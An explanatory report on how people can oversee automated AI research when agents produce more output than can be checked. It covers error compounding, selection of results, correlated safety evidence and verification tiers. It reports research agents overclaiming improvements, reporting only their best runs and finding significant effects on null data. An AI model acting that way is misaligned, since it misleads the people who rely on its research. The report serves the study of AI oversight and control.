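# Overseeing automated AI research when its output exceeds what the overseer can check

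## What is automated AI research, and how much of it happens now?

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to build and study other AI systems. Its central tool is the research agent, an AI system that chooses and carries out its own steps in a research task, such as writing code, running experiments or drafting a paper. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research organisation, calls the practice "AI R&D automation". According to AISI's *Technical primer* of November 2026, agents at AI companies write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and in some projects they also propose and test their own ideas. People still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

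This research produces more capable AI systems, which can then do more of the research. AISI uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only for the end point of that loop, where it runs without human intervention. It is uncertain how far and how fast companies will move towards that point, and AISI sees reasons for progress to slow down as well as speed up. Practical problems start much earlier, once agents produce more than the people responsible for the work can check.

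### One project, from question to decision

Suppose a company trains language models, the programs behind chatbots, on text from the web, much of which consists of near-copies of other pages. In an ordinary research project, its team might ask whether a model learns school mathematics better if they remove the copies first. The steps from that question to a conclusion make up a research pipeline, and agents can take part at every stage.

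A person may supply the question in one sentence. An agent can also propose forty questions, each with a paragraph of reasons and a list of earlier papers. Whoever picks one has to read the paragraphs and know the papers well enough to spot a question that was settled years ago. The next step is to find an idea for answering the question. For example, the agent might propose comparing pages by the word sequences they share and dropping one page from every pair that overlaps by more than 80 per cent. This proposal takes two minutes to read, but it takes longer to see that the filter may remove the pages that teach mathematics, because mathematical writing repeats the same formulas for good reason.

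Then the agent writes the filter, changes the training program, and writes tests of whether the filter works. This code could easily run to several thousand lines. A human would need to read the tests as well as the rest of the code, since an agent that misread the task may repeat the mistake in its tests. Next, the agent trains, say, ten small models, five on filtered text and five on unfiltered, watching the runs and restarting any that crash. This produces configuration files and logs (records of what each program did) that are far too long for anyone to read through. A careful reader would at least look at every restart, because a run that resumed with a different setting no longer makes a fair comparison.

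The selection of results is the easiest stage for a reader to miss. An agent may try thirty versions of the filter and report only the best one. Suppose that none of the thirty helps, and that each has an independent 5 per cent chance of looking helpful by luck. The probability that at least one looks helpful is then 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79 per cent. To guard against this, a human has to look at the twenty-nine results that the report leaves out, or at least know that they exist.

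In the analysis, the agent turns raw scores into averages, error margins and a chart, and concludes that the filter adds two points on a mathematics test. To check this, a person has to read the analysis script, the raw scores and a sample of the test questions, in case the training text contained copies of those questions. The write-up is perhaps ten pages long and easy to read, but comparing it with the code and the logs is hard. The last step is deciding whether to adopt the filter for the company's next large model. An agent may make a recommendation, but a person would need to have read all the earlier material to judge it independently.

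The research lead is an overseer, the person or organisation that must decide whether to rely on the pipeline's output. Overseers can also be outside the company, such as a government institute that has to decide whether to believe the company's safety results. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, point out that flaws which spread into a trained model are expensive to repair, because the model must be retrained, and that nobody may be able to detect them. An AI system might in principle also corrupt such a project deliberately, but every error described here can happen unintentionally.

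### What it means to check something

Checking covers several activities that establish different things. One is verification, which means establishing that a specific claim is correct by proof, test or inspection. If an engineer plants a hundred known copies in a sample of text and confirms that the filter removes them all, the engineer has verified one claim about the filter but learned nothing about whether filtering helps with mathematics.

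Reproduction means running the same code on the same data and getting the same result. A colleague reruns the ten training runs and the analysis, and gets the two points again. AI systems have become good at this. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for reproduction. An AI system receives a published paper's code and data and has to rerun everything to obtain the paper's results. Success rates rose from roughly 20 per cent in 2024 to the top of the benchmark's range fifteen months later.

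Anthropic uses the word "replicate" for that exercise. In the stricter sense, replication means getting the same finding from a fresh implementation or a new experiment. For example, another team might write its own filter from the description, train its own models and check whether the mathematics scores rise. The difference matters when the code has a bug. If the analysis script counted some wrong answers as right, a rerun will return the same two points, but a team that wrote its own script would probably get a different number.

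Parts of the project also differ in whether anyone can tell success from failure. Crisp tasks have clear success criteria on which experts reliably agree, such as making the filter run twice as fast without changing its output. Other tasks are fuzzy, meaning that they lack such criteria and reasonable experts may disagree about how well someone has done them. Examples include deciding whether a gain of two points justifies further work and judging whether the write-up explains the gain correctly. On some fuzzy tasks, human judgement errs systematically, so approval does not show that the work is correct.

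### How far automation has gone

Bodkin and colleagues note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75 per cent of their new code. That share is a weak measure of how much research is automated, because writing code is only one stage of research. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a broader measure.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index sorts the company's research work by how large a part AI plays in it, using a scale that the research organisation Epoch AI devised. Claude "led" 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February, according to the business outlet Inc. Russia, which summarised a letter from AISI containing these figures. Bodkin and colleagues quote the definition, under which Claude leads when it is "completing most of the task end to end from a high-level ask" while a human "supervises, course-corrects, and approves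 outputs".

As Bodkin and colleagues observe, that wording does not require the human to understand what he or she approves. In the filtering project, Claude would count as leading if a researcher asked for better mathematics scores, told the agent at one point to use smaller models, glanced at the chart and accepted the filter. It would also count as leading if the researcher had studied every line. So the index measures how much work people delegate, and an overseer cannot tell from it how much anyone checked. In August, over 90 per cent of Anthropic's research work stood at the level "AI collaborates" or higher, meaning that AI contributed substantially. But Anthropic had recorded no case of a new model's development running without people, Inc. Russia reports.

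OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, counts something else, namely how often agents finish a research task without human help. It groups the tasks by how long they would take a person. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives these rates:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
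| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but did considerably worse at launching them. They succeeded at 69 per cent of communication tasks, 58 per cent of analysis tasks, 43 per cent of tasks on research infrastructure and 25 per cent of tasks on software that runs finished models for users. A team with the filtering project could therefore usually leave an agent to watch the ten runs, but would have to step in more often when starting them or building the infrastructure around them. TechRadar also reports that even a task that looks complete may need substantial correction by a person. The success rates therefore depend partly on someone noticing the mistakes.

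In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes the company's definition, a system for "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition excludes most of the fuzzy work. Around the same time, Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reported that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. That share is not directly comparable to the 35 per cent in the table, which is a share of all tasks in that group, not just the successful ones. According to the company's post, quoted in Fortune (2026), people at OpenAI still judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale,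 pause or deploy a system. However, agents increasingly produce the material that those people judge.

All of these numbers are the companies' own reports about themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI decide what counts as leading a task or finishing one, and OpenAI relies on estimates of how long a person would have needed. AISI acknowledges that much of the available data rests on developers' internal assessments. The direction of any bias is hard to guess, because a company might want to look advanced to investors or restrained to regulators. The two companies' figures can't be compared, since one classifies work by the AI's role in it and the other counts tasks the AI completed unaided. The rise in each company's figures is better evidence than any single figure, provided the company measured the same way each time. As TechRadar points out, OpenAI's figures on research activity do not by themselves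 establish that science is moving faster.

### Too much to read, or too hard to understand

An overseer can fall behind because there is too much to read, or because the material is too hard to understand. When five thousand lines of filter code are written in one afternoon, a competent engineer could follow any of them, but nobody has time to read them all. If the agent instead explained the two-point gain with mathematics that no one on the team could follow, even a free month might not be enough to check it.

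The remedies differ too. An organisation with too much output to read can reduce the problem by hiring more readers, or it can read one part carefully and reach a useful verdict on it. Extra readers help little when the output is too difficult, if none of them can judge the argument.

AI systems already produce more output than people can review. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that by June 2026 human code review had become the bottleneck inside Anthropic, because the company had sped up the writing of code. According to Fortune, the number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached its highest level in mid-August since the company began tracking it in January 2025. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also found that human review comments per line of code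 have fallen in leading open-source AI projects.

OpenAI's count of agent labour gives a rough idea of how much work there is to check. At the start of 2026, a researcher there directed about half an eight-hour day of agent work per working day, according to figures in Inc. Russia. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* put the ratio at 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August, and by late November AISI was citing a figure of almost six. Someone who spent a whole eight-hour day inspecting six days of agent work would have ten minutes for each hour of that work. The average understates the load for the heaviest users. Fortune reported that most OpenAI staff used agents sparingly in September while a few ran many at once. Spending on agents is similarly uneven.

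*#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post by ai-monitor about the AISI letter, reports that about 30,000 agents work at once on Anthropic's internal platform. An automated monitor flagged about 100,000 logs for attention, and people read about 50 of them, or one in two thousand. These figures are second-hand, and the period they cover is not given. Researchers may well read other logs in the course of their own work, but this ratio covers only logs that the company's own monitor had flagged.

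AISI's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) is four pages long and dated 29 November. Burnham asked AISI to publish it the next day, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. In Inc. Russia's summary, AISI argues that if AI systems produce more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to hand the checking to other AI systems, and errors those systems miss can affect the development of later generations. AISI regards this as a danger of partial automation, well short of any system that builds its successor alone. It plans to publish draft voluntary standards.

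AISI's main conclusion is that, on the current course, AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, which it says it believes "though remain highly uncertain". Burnham read this conclusion to a parliamentary committee, as reported in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Progress could slow if computing power or new training data runs short, or if AI systems cannot interpret ambiguous results on their own. AISI is firmer about present safeguards, and sees "no reliable evidence" that they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. Unlike the forecast, the review bottleneck at Anthropic concerns the present, though the evidence for it is again the company's own report.

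There is much less evidence that agents' research has become too hard for experts to understand. Researchers who work on scalable oversight (methods that let a weaker overseer judge the work of a stronger system, usually with help from AI) have long had this kind of difficulty in mind. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of work threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before AI systems produce work that experts can't understand. They have a reason to stress this point because they are proposing a new kind of audit, but the evidence from 2026 so far supports them. AISI's remark about ambiguous results suggests that agents are still worse than people at some of the less clearly defined stages of research.

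Over time, however, work that is hard to check only because there is so much of it may also become hard to understand. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) on developers learning a new programming library. Using AI impaired their ability to understand the concepts, read code and debug, without a significant gain in efficiency on average. The developers were learning an unfamiliar library, so the result may not apply to senior researchers at an AI company. But an Anthropic employee has described "days where everything breaks and I don't understand why". In the filtering project, a researcher who stops reading the filter code because there is too much of it may find, some months later, that they can no longer follow it when they need to.

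## How does overseeing a research pipeline differ from checking a single answer?

A person can check a single answer by looking only at that answer. For example, an engineer who tests the filter with planted copies need not know what else the agent did that week. Overseeing a whole pipeline is harder because its conclusion depends on a chain of earlier steps and may be the best of many attempts. The overseer must also weigh that conclusion together with others, and the company may build it into the next model. Each of these points can introduce an error that a careful reading of the final report would miss.

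### Errors pass from one step to the next

Each step of a project uses the output of earlier steps. Suppose a project has 20 steps, an agent gets each one right 98 per cent of the time, and a mistake anywhere spoils the conclusion. If mistakes occur independently, all 20 steps are right with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 67 per cent. An overseer who inspected one step at random would find nothing wrong 98 times out of 100, although about one project in three reaches an unsound conclusion. Each step would have to be about 99.7 per cent reliable for 95 per cent of projects to reach a sound conclusion.

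Real pipelines often do better than this. *meta-pipe* (2026), which describes a ten-stage agent pipeline for reviewing scientific literature, gives a similar calculation (95 per cent per stage, 60 per cent overall) and then explains why the calculation overstates the problem. People correct some errors at the points where they have to make a decision. Many errors also do not compound. If an agent wrongly excludes one study, the review lacks that study, but later stages can still handle the others correctly. The statistical stages run on ordinary software, which does not make a language model's mistakes. In the filtering project, losing one of the ten training runs to a random crash would make the result less precise but would not bias it.

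Other errors do carry through to later stages, and they can become harder to see as they do. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that had to measure the average error of weather forecasts on a grid of 240 longitudes by 121 latitudes. Its program crashed because two arrays had incompatible shapes. The agent fixed the multiplication that caused the crash, but the matching division still used the number of latitudes instead of the number of longitudes. This made the average squared error almost twice as large as it should have been, and its square root, which the task asked for, about 41 per cent too large. The bug inflated the errors of both forecasts being compared by the same factor, so every ratio and ranking stayed correct. The results made sense overall, and the agent did not catch the mistake when it reviewed its own work.

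It therefore matters where in the pipeline an overseer checks. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) reports measurements on a chain of agents that handled numerical questions in finance, each passing its work to the next. The probability that a made-up claim escaped detection rose from 24.6 per cent at the first hand-over to 89.3 per cent at the last, perhaps because each stage summarises the one before and loses details that would expose an error. These rates apply only to finance, but if AI research follows the same pattern, the final write-up is the worst place to check. In the filtering project, an hour spent reading a sample of the removed pages, before any model trains on the rest, could be more useful than a day spent on the finished report.

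A later stage does not automatically check an earlier one. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) identifies this as the main weakness of pipelines that run in a fixed order, since the next stage may misrepresent the earlier work and leave it unverified. As *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) points out, even a reviewing agent at the end often works from the same evidence as the agent that wrote the report, and so tests whether the report is internally consistent.

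Agents also build on their own unconfirmed results. In *Open-Endedness Bench*, Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026) examined the records of 119 agent runs on tasks such as improving a trained language model and designing chips. The logged results supported only 16 to 29 per cent of the improvements the agents claimed. An agent that adopts a false improvement as its new starting point will compare every later variant with the wrong baseline, even if it calculates each comparison correctly.

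### Results come from a larger set of attempts

Agents can run many experiments cheaply, and people mostly see the ones that worked. Suppose an agent tests 200 worthless ideas and 10 good ones. Its test passes a worthless idea 5 per cent of the time (the false-positive rate) and detects a good one 80 per cent of the time (the test's power). On average, 10 worthless ideas and 8 good ones pass, so 10 of the 18 reported successes are false.

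An overseer who reads the 18 reports one by one will find nothing wrong with any of them. In each, the code works, the comparison is fair, and a worthless idea would do this well only one time in twenty. If the agent had instead tested 10 worthless ideas and 10 good ones, its reports would look the same, but only about one in seventeen would be false. The two cases differ only in the runs that the agent discarded, so the overseer needs a record of those runs.

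With that record, the overseer knows that the pipeline tested 210 ideas and reported 18 successes, and can ask for a second test of those 18. Reproducing the original results would only return the same 18 successes. If each idea were tested in a new experiment instead, on average 0.5 worthless ideas and 6.4 good ones would pass, which would reduce the share of worthless ideas among the successes from 56 per cent to about 7 per cent.

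Selection also exaggerates the size of a gain. Suppose that none of the thirty filters in the filtering project helps, but that scores vary by chance with a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of one point. The best of the thirty will then appear about two points better than no filter, which is the gain the agent reported. Chance variation of this size is realistic. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts by agents at a standard set of programming problems. An agent's score from a single pass through the problems varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which pass they used, and they warn that reported improvements of two or three points may be noise.

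The same thing happens when people compare agents. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports more than 5,000 runs of small coding agents, in which three modified agents led in a first round of tests. On new tasks their gains were −0.35, −0.39 and +4.10 points, and even the 4.10-point gain did not pass the statistical test across different code repositories. The report explains that such a first-round leader is "ahead by selection".

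A research pipeline can produce misleading results without anyone intending it. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave agents simulated data from a trial of an employment programme with 2,000 participants, in which the programme had no effect. The agents could choose among nine outcomes, such as earnings and self-rated health, each measured at two dates. They could also decide which participants to include and how to set up the analysis. The researchers asked the agents for a "compelling, defensible finding" and encouraged them to explain their choices and discuss the exploratory nature of the result. A sound test of an effect chosen in advance would have been statistically significant about 5 per cent of the time, but four leading agents reported a significant result between 54 and 98 per cent of the time.

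Gunsilius and his co-authors then ran the agents' finished analysis programs on new data that again contained no effect. The programs now gave a significant result in only 4.1 to 5.9 per cent of cases, as valid ones should. So each analysis was sound on its own, and an expert who read it line by line would have had no grounds for rejecting it. The error came from choosing an analysis after seeing the data. Some agents noticed the danger and corrected for the number of analyses they had tried, but this did not fix the problem, because the set of analyses they counted also depended on the data.

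There is similar evidence from AI research itself. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, studied two open-source systems that carry out whole projects. Both use results on the test set, the data meant to be held back for a final measurement, to choose which experiments to report. They favour experiments that do well on the test set, even if those experiments did badly on the data meant for making such choices. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) summarises a case study called InnovationEval, in which agents carried out many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned this only in passing or not at all. After the evaluator corrected for this selection, little of the claimed improvement remained.

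Luo and colleagues also had language models audit the projects for flaws of this kind. The models gave the right yes-or-no verdict 51 per cent of the time when they were given only the finished paper, and 74 per cent of the time when they were also given the logs and code.

Outsiders often cannot get such records. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) reviewed 24 automated research systems in *Autonomous Research Agents* and found that 83 per cent release their code and 67 per cent disclose how they select their results, but only 38 per cent release the random seeds or execution records needed to retrace a run. The 67 per cent figure is rough, because a second reader agreed with the first on that item only 60 per cent of the time. A stated selection policy is also weaker evidence than a record, because the overseer has to trust that the agent followed the policy.

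If the record is missing or incomplete, an overseer can sometimes work out the effect of selection by running the agent again. Gunsilius and colleagues repeatedly reset the agent, gave it the same instructions and a random tenth of the data, and noted whether it chose the same analysis as before. In the main simulation, it did so in 10.1 per cent of the samples where that analysis looked at least as impressive as it had originally, and in 0.31 per cent of the others. They use this difference to calculate how much to weaken the original claim. The correction cut the rate of false findings from 98 per cent to 5.1 per cent.

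But the correction took 640 further runs of the agent for each finding, and it also misses some true results. When the researchers put a real effect into the data, a test fixed in advance detected it 79 per cent of the time, while the corrected test, here with 240 further runs, detected it about 50 per cent of the time. The method also doesn't cover selection by people, who can't be reset as the agent can. A researcher who reads the agent's first results and changes the instructions has also made a choice based on the data.

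Agents do not always select results in their own favour. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports on two projects in which agents did all of the research engineering. The agents started out with marketable claims but gave them up for negative results, and the reviewers found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. Two projects are too few to show how common this is. The reviewers could reach their verdict only because they had read the raw exchanges with the model and all the code the agents committed.

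Even a complete list of an agent's runs omits the reasonable analyses it did not try. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) describes agents with different personas that analysed the same data to answer the same question. They reached different and often opposite conclusions that matched their personas' beliefs, and the main problem was often selective reporting among defensible methods. The paper proposes having agents run and log many plausible analyses, so that a reader can see whether the reported result is typical or extreme. In the filtering project, agents would vary choices such as the mathematics test and the size of the models, and report how often the filter helps.

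### Sound studies can add up to a wrong conclusion

Even if every step is correct and the overseer has seen every run, someone still has to decide what the results mean together. This matters most for safety, because a single experiment can rarely show whether a powerful new AI system is safe to use. Researchers instead need an overall safety assessment, which is a judgement, based on many research results, of how likely the system is to be unsafe.

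*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving, AISI, 2026) argues that an assessment built from many results can be badly wrong even if each result is right within its stated uncertainty. The paper is about alignment research, which tries to ensure that AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. In its example, research agents produce ten papers, each with some evidence that the next model is safe. The papers would together make a strong case if they were independent, but they may all rely on the same theory of how language models come to behave as they do. If that theory is wrong, all ten papers mislead in the same direction, and the model is much more likely to be unsafe than their combined evidence suggests.

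As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that a safe model passes each of ten studies with probability 0.9, and an unsafe one with probability 0.3. One pass then favours safety by 3 to 1. If the studies are independent, ten passes favour it by 3¹⁰ to 1, or about 59,000 to 1.

Now suppose that all ten studies rely on the assumption that the test questions resemble the situations in which people will use the model, and that this assumption has a 10 per cent chance of being false. If it is false, an unsafe model passes each study with probability 0.9, just as a safe model does. A safe model passes all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, about 0.349. An unsafe model passes all ten with probability 0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰, about 0.0349. Ten passes therefore favour safety by only about 10 to 1. An overseer who initially thought both possibilities equally likely should conclude that the model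 has about one chance in 11 of being unsafe. Treating the studies as independent would have put that chance at about one in 59,000.

| Number of studies, all passed | Odds in favour of safety if independent | Odds with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 9 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| 5 | 243 to 1 | 9.6 to 1 |
| 10 | about 59,000 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 20 | about 3.5 billion to 1 | 10 to 1 |

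More studies of the same kind hardly help after the fifth. An unsafe model can pass them all by luck, or because the assumption is false and the studies cannot distinguish safe models from unsafe ones. Further studies reduce only the probability of passing by luck, which is soon very small. The odds that the model is safe can therefore never exceed 10 to 1, which is one divided by the probability that the assumption is false. Agents can produce many more such studies with little effort, so a company could easily collect a large body of evidence that barely improves these odds.

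Testing the assumption itself would be far more useful. If a separate experiment cut the chance that it is false to 1 per cent, the same ten passes would favour safety by almost 100 to 1. Using studies that rest on different assumptions also helps. If five studies rest on one assumption and five on another, and each assumption has an independent 10 per cent chance of being false, ten passes would favour safety by about 93 to 1.

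Trusting AI-generated research less gives overseers only limited protection against false confidence if they discount each paper separately. Suppose an overseer counts each pass as 1.5 to 1 evidence instead of 3 to 1. Ten passes still multiply to about 58 to 1, almost six times too much, and twenty to more than 3,000 to 1. The discount has to apply to the whole group of papers, so the overseer must know that they form a group.

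Bowkis and colleagues name three sources of such correlated uncertainty. Research agents may share an underlying model, training data or reward, human reviewers may share biases, and research papers may share methods and concepts. An overseer can easily spot some of these links, such as two papers using the same technique to examine a model's internal workings, but others are unknown. Comparing papers in pairs would not reveal every link, because three papers can depend on one another as a group even though no two of them are correlated. The links can also change suddenly. If a new model gains an ability that earlier papers assumed it would lack, every paper that relied on that assumption fails at the same time.

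A Bayesian belief network is a diagram for keeping track of known links between claims. Each claim is a node, arrows show which claims affect which others, and a table at each node gives the claim's probability for every combination of the claims that feed into it. For the ten studies, the diagram would have one node for "the model is safe", another for "the test questions resemble real use", and one for each of the ten results, with arrows from the first two nodes to every result. A computer can then work out the odds of 10 to 1. Bowkis and colleagues point out that researchers have already proposed such networks for safety cases, the structured arguments engineers use to justify that a system is safe to operate.

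However, the calculation's accuracy depends on the diagram. If the builders don't think to include a node for the shared assumption, the same network returns 59,000 to 1. They also have to supply the 10 per cent figure, and there may be no data to base it on. But building the network does require them to write their assumptions down, so a critic can dispute a particular arrow or number.

Another option is to combine fewer papers. An agent could pick out the handful that matter most, but the overseer would then depend on its judgement of what matters. Bowkis and colleagues instead suggest a process they call compactification. An agent would periodically produce a few new studies designed to capture what had been learned from a large body of papers. A second agent would see only the new studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original papers. The accuracy of its predictions would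 serve as a score for the new studies, and developers could train agents to raise it. People would then have perhaps five papers to examine closely instead of five hundred, with fewer links between them to work out.

This proposal has no results yet. The score also measures agreement with the original papers, not with the truth, so if all five hundred share a false assumption, a condensed version that inherits it will predict their conclusions very well. The main benefit may be that human readers are more likely to notice a questionable assumption when each of the five papers in front of them states it.

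### Flaws are built into the next model

A wrong answer to a single question usually affects only the people who rely on it, but a wrong result in AI research can become part of the next model, which may then do research itself. Suppose the filter in the filtering project does remove good mathematical pages, and the company adopts it. The next model learns less mathematics, and the company may then use that model to design the next filter.

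The flaw can also be in an evaluation. If copies of the test questions have leaked into the training text, every later comparison favours methods that help a model memorise, so the team keeps adopting them. A flaw in the reward, the score that training teaches a model to raise, affects the model more directly. If a grading program gives high marks to confident explanations whether or not they are correct, the next model learns to write confident explanations, including of its own experiments.

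Bowkis and colleagues describe the loop as a sequence of agents. Agent N helps carry out the research on Agent N+1 and produce its safety assessment. If the assessment is good enough, the company deploys Agent N+1, which joins the workforce that assesses Agent N+2. People hand over more of the work at each round. People still devise most of the measures that agents optimize for, but the authors expect agents to devise more of them, with flaws that are harder for people to spot. A flaw in a measure spreads to all later research that uses that measure as a target.

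Flaws accumulate when later rounds of checking cannot detect them. Suppose that each round of research introduces ten flaws, and that checks catch 80 per cent of all flaws present, old or new. Two flaws remain after the first round, and the number remaining never rises above 2.5. Now suppose that the checks catch 80 per cent of the new flaws but none of the inherited ones, because the inherited flaws are in the data and evaluations that the checkers rely on. Two more flaws then remain after every round, making 20 after ten rounds. A company that measured only the share of new flaws its checks catch would get 80 per cent in both cases.

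*The Industrialization of Research* (2026) calls the process "reingestion" and warns that a pipeline can drift away from reality without any single step appearing to cause it. The paper assumes that the agents producing results and those checking them share the same models and data. It argues that such drift could happen, but does not measure it in a working pipeline.

Human science has the same weaknesses, and it has made progress anyway. Researchers build on each other's mistakes and favour striking results, and whole fields have accepted false ideas. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a substance thought to carry light waves. Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led physicists to abandon it. On this view, researchers will also discover errors in automated research when later results conflict with them,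 perhaps sooner because agents work quickly.

Bowkis and colleagues discuss the aether themselves and agree that repeated testing often corrects errors of judgement. But they argue that this works well only where hypotheses are easy to test, as in physics, and has been less successful in psychology. In alignment research, the test may also come too late. If a dangerous model is wrongly assessed as safe, the company may deploy it before anyone discovers the mistake, and the harm may be irreversible.

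This answer is convincing for some parts of the pipeline and much less so for others. The authors say that capabilities research gets quick and fairly reliable feedback, because a team can train a model, measure it and try again. They also acknowledge that misaligned behaviour in current models is often easy to catch. If a safety assessment of one of today's models is wrong, the company might therefore discover the error while the model is in use and still have time to withdraw it. The argument is strongest for future models that could do serious damage before anyone noticed a problem. Running experiments faster does not solve this, because agents that run a thousand more experiments against a flawed evaluation will only become more confident in the wrong result.

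If the filtering project reached a wrong conclusion about mathematics, the company would probably find out when its next large model did worse on a new test. If the project wrongly concluded that the filter makes models safer, there might be no test to reveal the error, and the company might first learn of it from an accident.

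## Which parts of the output can be verified or reproduced?

An overseer can establish some claims in a research project almost beyond doubt and others hardly at all. Ding and colleagues rank the available checks by soundness (whether a claim that passes must be true) and by resistance to gaming (how hard it is to pass when the claim is false). Formal proof is the first of their eight tiers, followed by executable tests, physical measurements and simulators, citations of sources, and scores from proxies and trained grading models. Expert judgement is only sixth, above weak signals such as logs and agreement among agents. A model's opinion of its own work is last.

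Expert review ranks this low because the tiers are ordered by how independent each check is of the agent. A persuasive write-up can mislead an expert, but it can't change whether a program returns the expected output. Ding and colleagues find that much automated research relies on the bottom four tiers.

The ranking applies to individual claims, and one project usually contains several kinds. In the filtering project, a test can show that the filter removes copies, but the explanation of why mathematics scores rose is supported only by judgement. Ding and colleagues warn that a well-checked claim often makes a weaker one beside it seem more credible than it should. Rerunning and replicating an experiment have no tier of their own. Both repeat a measurement, so their value depends on how good the original measurement was.

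### Formal proof

A proof assistant, such as the widely used Lean, is a program that checks mathematical proofs. Someone writes a statement and its proof in a formal language, and a small core program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms and the rules of logic.

For example, a proof assistant can check a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. Formally, "a is even" means that a = 2m for some whole number m. The claim is then that if a = 2m and b = 2n, there is a whole number k with a + b = 2k. The proof supplies k = m + n, and the proof assistant's kernel confirms that 2m + 2n = 2(m + n), so nobody has to read the proof or trust its author.

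A person still has to check that the formal statement matches what the author meant. Suppose the author mistyped the definition, so that "a is even" means a = m for some whole number m. Every whole number would then count as even. The theorem would still be true and Lean would accept a proof of it, but it would no longer be about even numbers. The kernel cannot detect this error because it only checks the proof against the formal statement. The maintainers of Lean Reservoir's *Formal Conjectures*, a public collection of open problems written in Lean, treat such misstatements as a known risk. They rely on careful human review and plan to use AlphaProof, an AI system for proving theorems, to help find them.

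Proofs that software is correct have the same gap. An agent might prove that no two pages in the filter's output are copies, but a filter that deletes every page also satisfies this condition. The proven statement must also require that every page in the input either survives or has a copy that does. Even then, the proof cannot show that "80 per cent overlap" is a sensible definition of a copy.

For a formal proof, the agent must hand over the statement, all definitions, any extra axioms and the proof file. A person reads everything except the proof, which is usually the longest part. However, most claims in AI research can't be proved this way. For example, whether removing copies improves mathematics scores depends on how real models behave on real text, which no one can derive from axioms.

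The largest trial has been in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation in which the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42 per cent of the main results have a version in Lean, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*.

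A day later the company withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also corrected proofs, statements and hypotheses in 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the sign error, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit at OpenAI.

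Lean automatically catches mistakes like a wrong sign. Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is worried about the results without a Lean version, which make up more than half of the total.

OpenAI announced three more results later that October, and TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yapay zeka modelleri matematik, bilgisayar bilimi ve fizikte üç bilimsel sonuca* reports that Lean confirmed them. One result concerns the mathematical existence of certain quantum field theories, which physicists use to describe particles. An expert still has to judge whether its formal definition describes the theories physicists mean.

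A formal proof also does not show that a result is new. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (noze, 2026) describes ten results that OpenAI published in August, each with a proof that a machine can recheck. The company said the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. But experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly.

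An overseer who wants to know what the model can do unaided cannot tell from a correct proof how it was found or whether people helped. OpenAI says that nearly every October manuscript came from a single prompt to a single agent. Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, advises treating such claims as unverified until the company releases the model and others can replicate the results.

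### Tests, reruns and replications

An executable test runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the output with what it should be. A pass shows that the program behaves correctly on those inputs and gives statistical evidence about others. Suppose an engineer plants 100 copies to test a filter that should catch them, and it catches them all. A filter that misses 3 per cent of such copies would have about a 5 per cent chance of doing this (0.97¹⁰⁰), so the test is good evidence against a miss rate that high. A filter that misses 1 per cent would pass about 37 per cent of the time.

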